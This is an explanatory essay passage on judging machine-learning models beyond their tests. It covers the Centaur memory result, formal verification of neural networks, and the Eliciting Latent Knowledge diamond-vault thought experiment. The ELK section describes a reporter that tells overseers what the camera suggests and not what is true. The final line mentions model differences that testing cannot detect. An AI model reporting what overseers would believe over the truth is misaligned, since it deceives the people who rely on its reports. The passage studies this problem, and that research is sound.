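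In a comment on Mayo's post, Bowers gives a more recent example. Centaur, a model of human behaviour, predicted people's responses better than existing cognitive models in 159 of 160 experiments. Those tests used data withheld from the same experiments. When Bowers and others changed the task, Centaur often recalled 256 digits correctly, while people manage about seven.

An editor at *Nature*, which had published Centaur, declined their commentary, partly on the grounds that nobody should expect the model to match people "in extreme situations". Bowers replies that a limited memory isn't an extreme thing to expect from a model of human memory. The two sides accept the same results but disagree about which inputs count. The editor's position is easiest to defend if people use Centaur only for the kinds of experiment it was trained on, but a model of human memory is most useful for predicting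 the results of experiments that nobody has run.

### Proofs about whole regions of inputs

*Formal verification* can settle what a model does on infinitely many inputs at once. Suppose part of the cow model computes the score 3*a* + *b* − 2, where *a* measures how cow-shaped the picture is and *b* how much grass it shows, both from 0 to 1. It answers "cow" if the score is positive. If *a* is at least 0.9, the score must lie between 0.7 and 2, so we know without testing that the answer is "cow" for every such picture.

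A verifier can carry such limits through a network layer by layer, but they become looser as it does so. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always 0, but a program that treats the two terms separately can only bound the result between −1 and 1. An exact method has to account for every combination of active and inactive neurons. With 300 neurons there can be up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, although good programs rule out most of them in groups.

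In 2017 Guy Katz and others used an exact method on networks of that size, which had five inputs and advised unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They proved, for instance, that within a stated range of distances and speeds, a network would never output "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was directly ahead and approaching. Later tools can check much larger image classifiers, but usually only for small changes to one picture at a time.

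A region of small changes can contain an enormous number of pictures. If each pixel in a 100-by-100 greyscale picture can become up to 4 levels lighter or darker, the region contains up to 9^10,000 pictures. A proof that a classifier gives them all the same answer is much stronger evidence than testing any sample of them. But if the original picture shows a cow, a new photograph of that cow taken from one step to the left will almost certainly fall outside the region. The proof also doesn't show that the answer is right. A verifier could prove that the model calls a certain statue a cow under every small change of brightness.

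To prove that the model agrees with people, someone must specify what people would answer. This is possible for aircraft, where "directly ahead and approaching" can be defined by distances and angles, but nobody has a formula that defines "cow" in terms of pixels. Verifiers get around this by assuming that a person's answer stays the same when the input changes very slightly, which is safe but covers only a small part of the possible inputs. They can more readily compare two programs, such as a network and a compressed copy of it, because both functions are fully available. A proof can then meet the support-wide criterion for a stated region.

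### Inputs that people can't judge

Finding the input on which two models disagree isn't enough if people can't tell what the right answer is. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault, which people watch through a camera. The system can predict what will happen in the vault, including events the camera would miss, such as a thief taking the diamond and putting a picture of it in front of the lens.

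People want to ask the system whether the diamond is still there, so they train a *reporter*, an extra part that reads the system's internal state and answers questions. They train it on cases where they are confident of the answer. A reporter that translates what the system has inferred about the diamond would fit this training perfectly, but so would one that predicts what a person would conclude from the camera.

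The translator and the predictor give the same answer whenever the camera shows the truth. When the thief's picture is in place, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, and the predictor answers that it is safe. If people label that case from the recording, their label will match the predictor's answer.

Here *h*(*x*) has a definite value, unlike in the case of the exploding goldfinch, which the words leave open. Anybody who could walk into the vault would know whether it contained a diamond, but the people who supply the labels don't have the clear view that the definition of *h* requires. The same could happen with more important questions that nobody can check directly, such as whether a complicated plan is safe.

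People can improve their view with more cameras, more time, or help from other AI systems. Some cases that used to mislead them can then serve as tests, and a reporter that predicts the judgment of someone with a single camera will fail those tests. But a reporter that predicts what people with the improved view would conclude will pass, and will still be wrong wherever that view misleads them.

Researchers have proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that two models can differ in ways that no feasible amount of testing would find, even where people can judge every input correctly.
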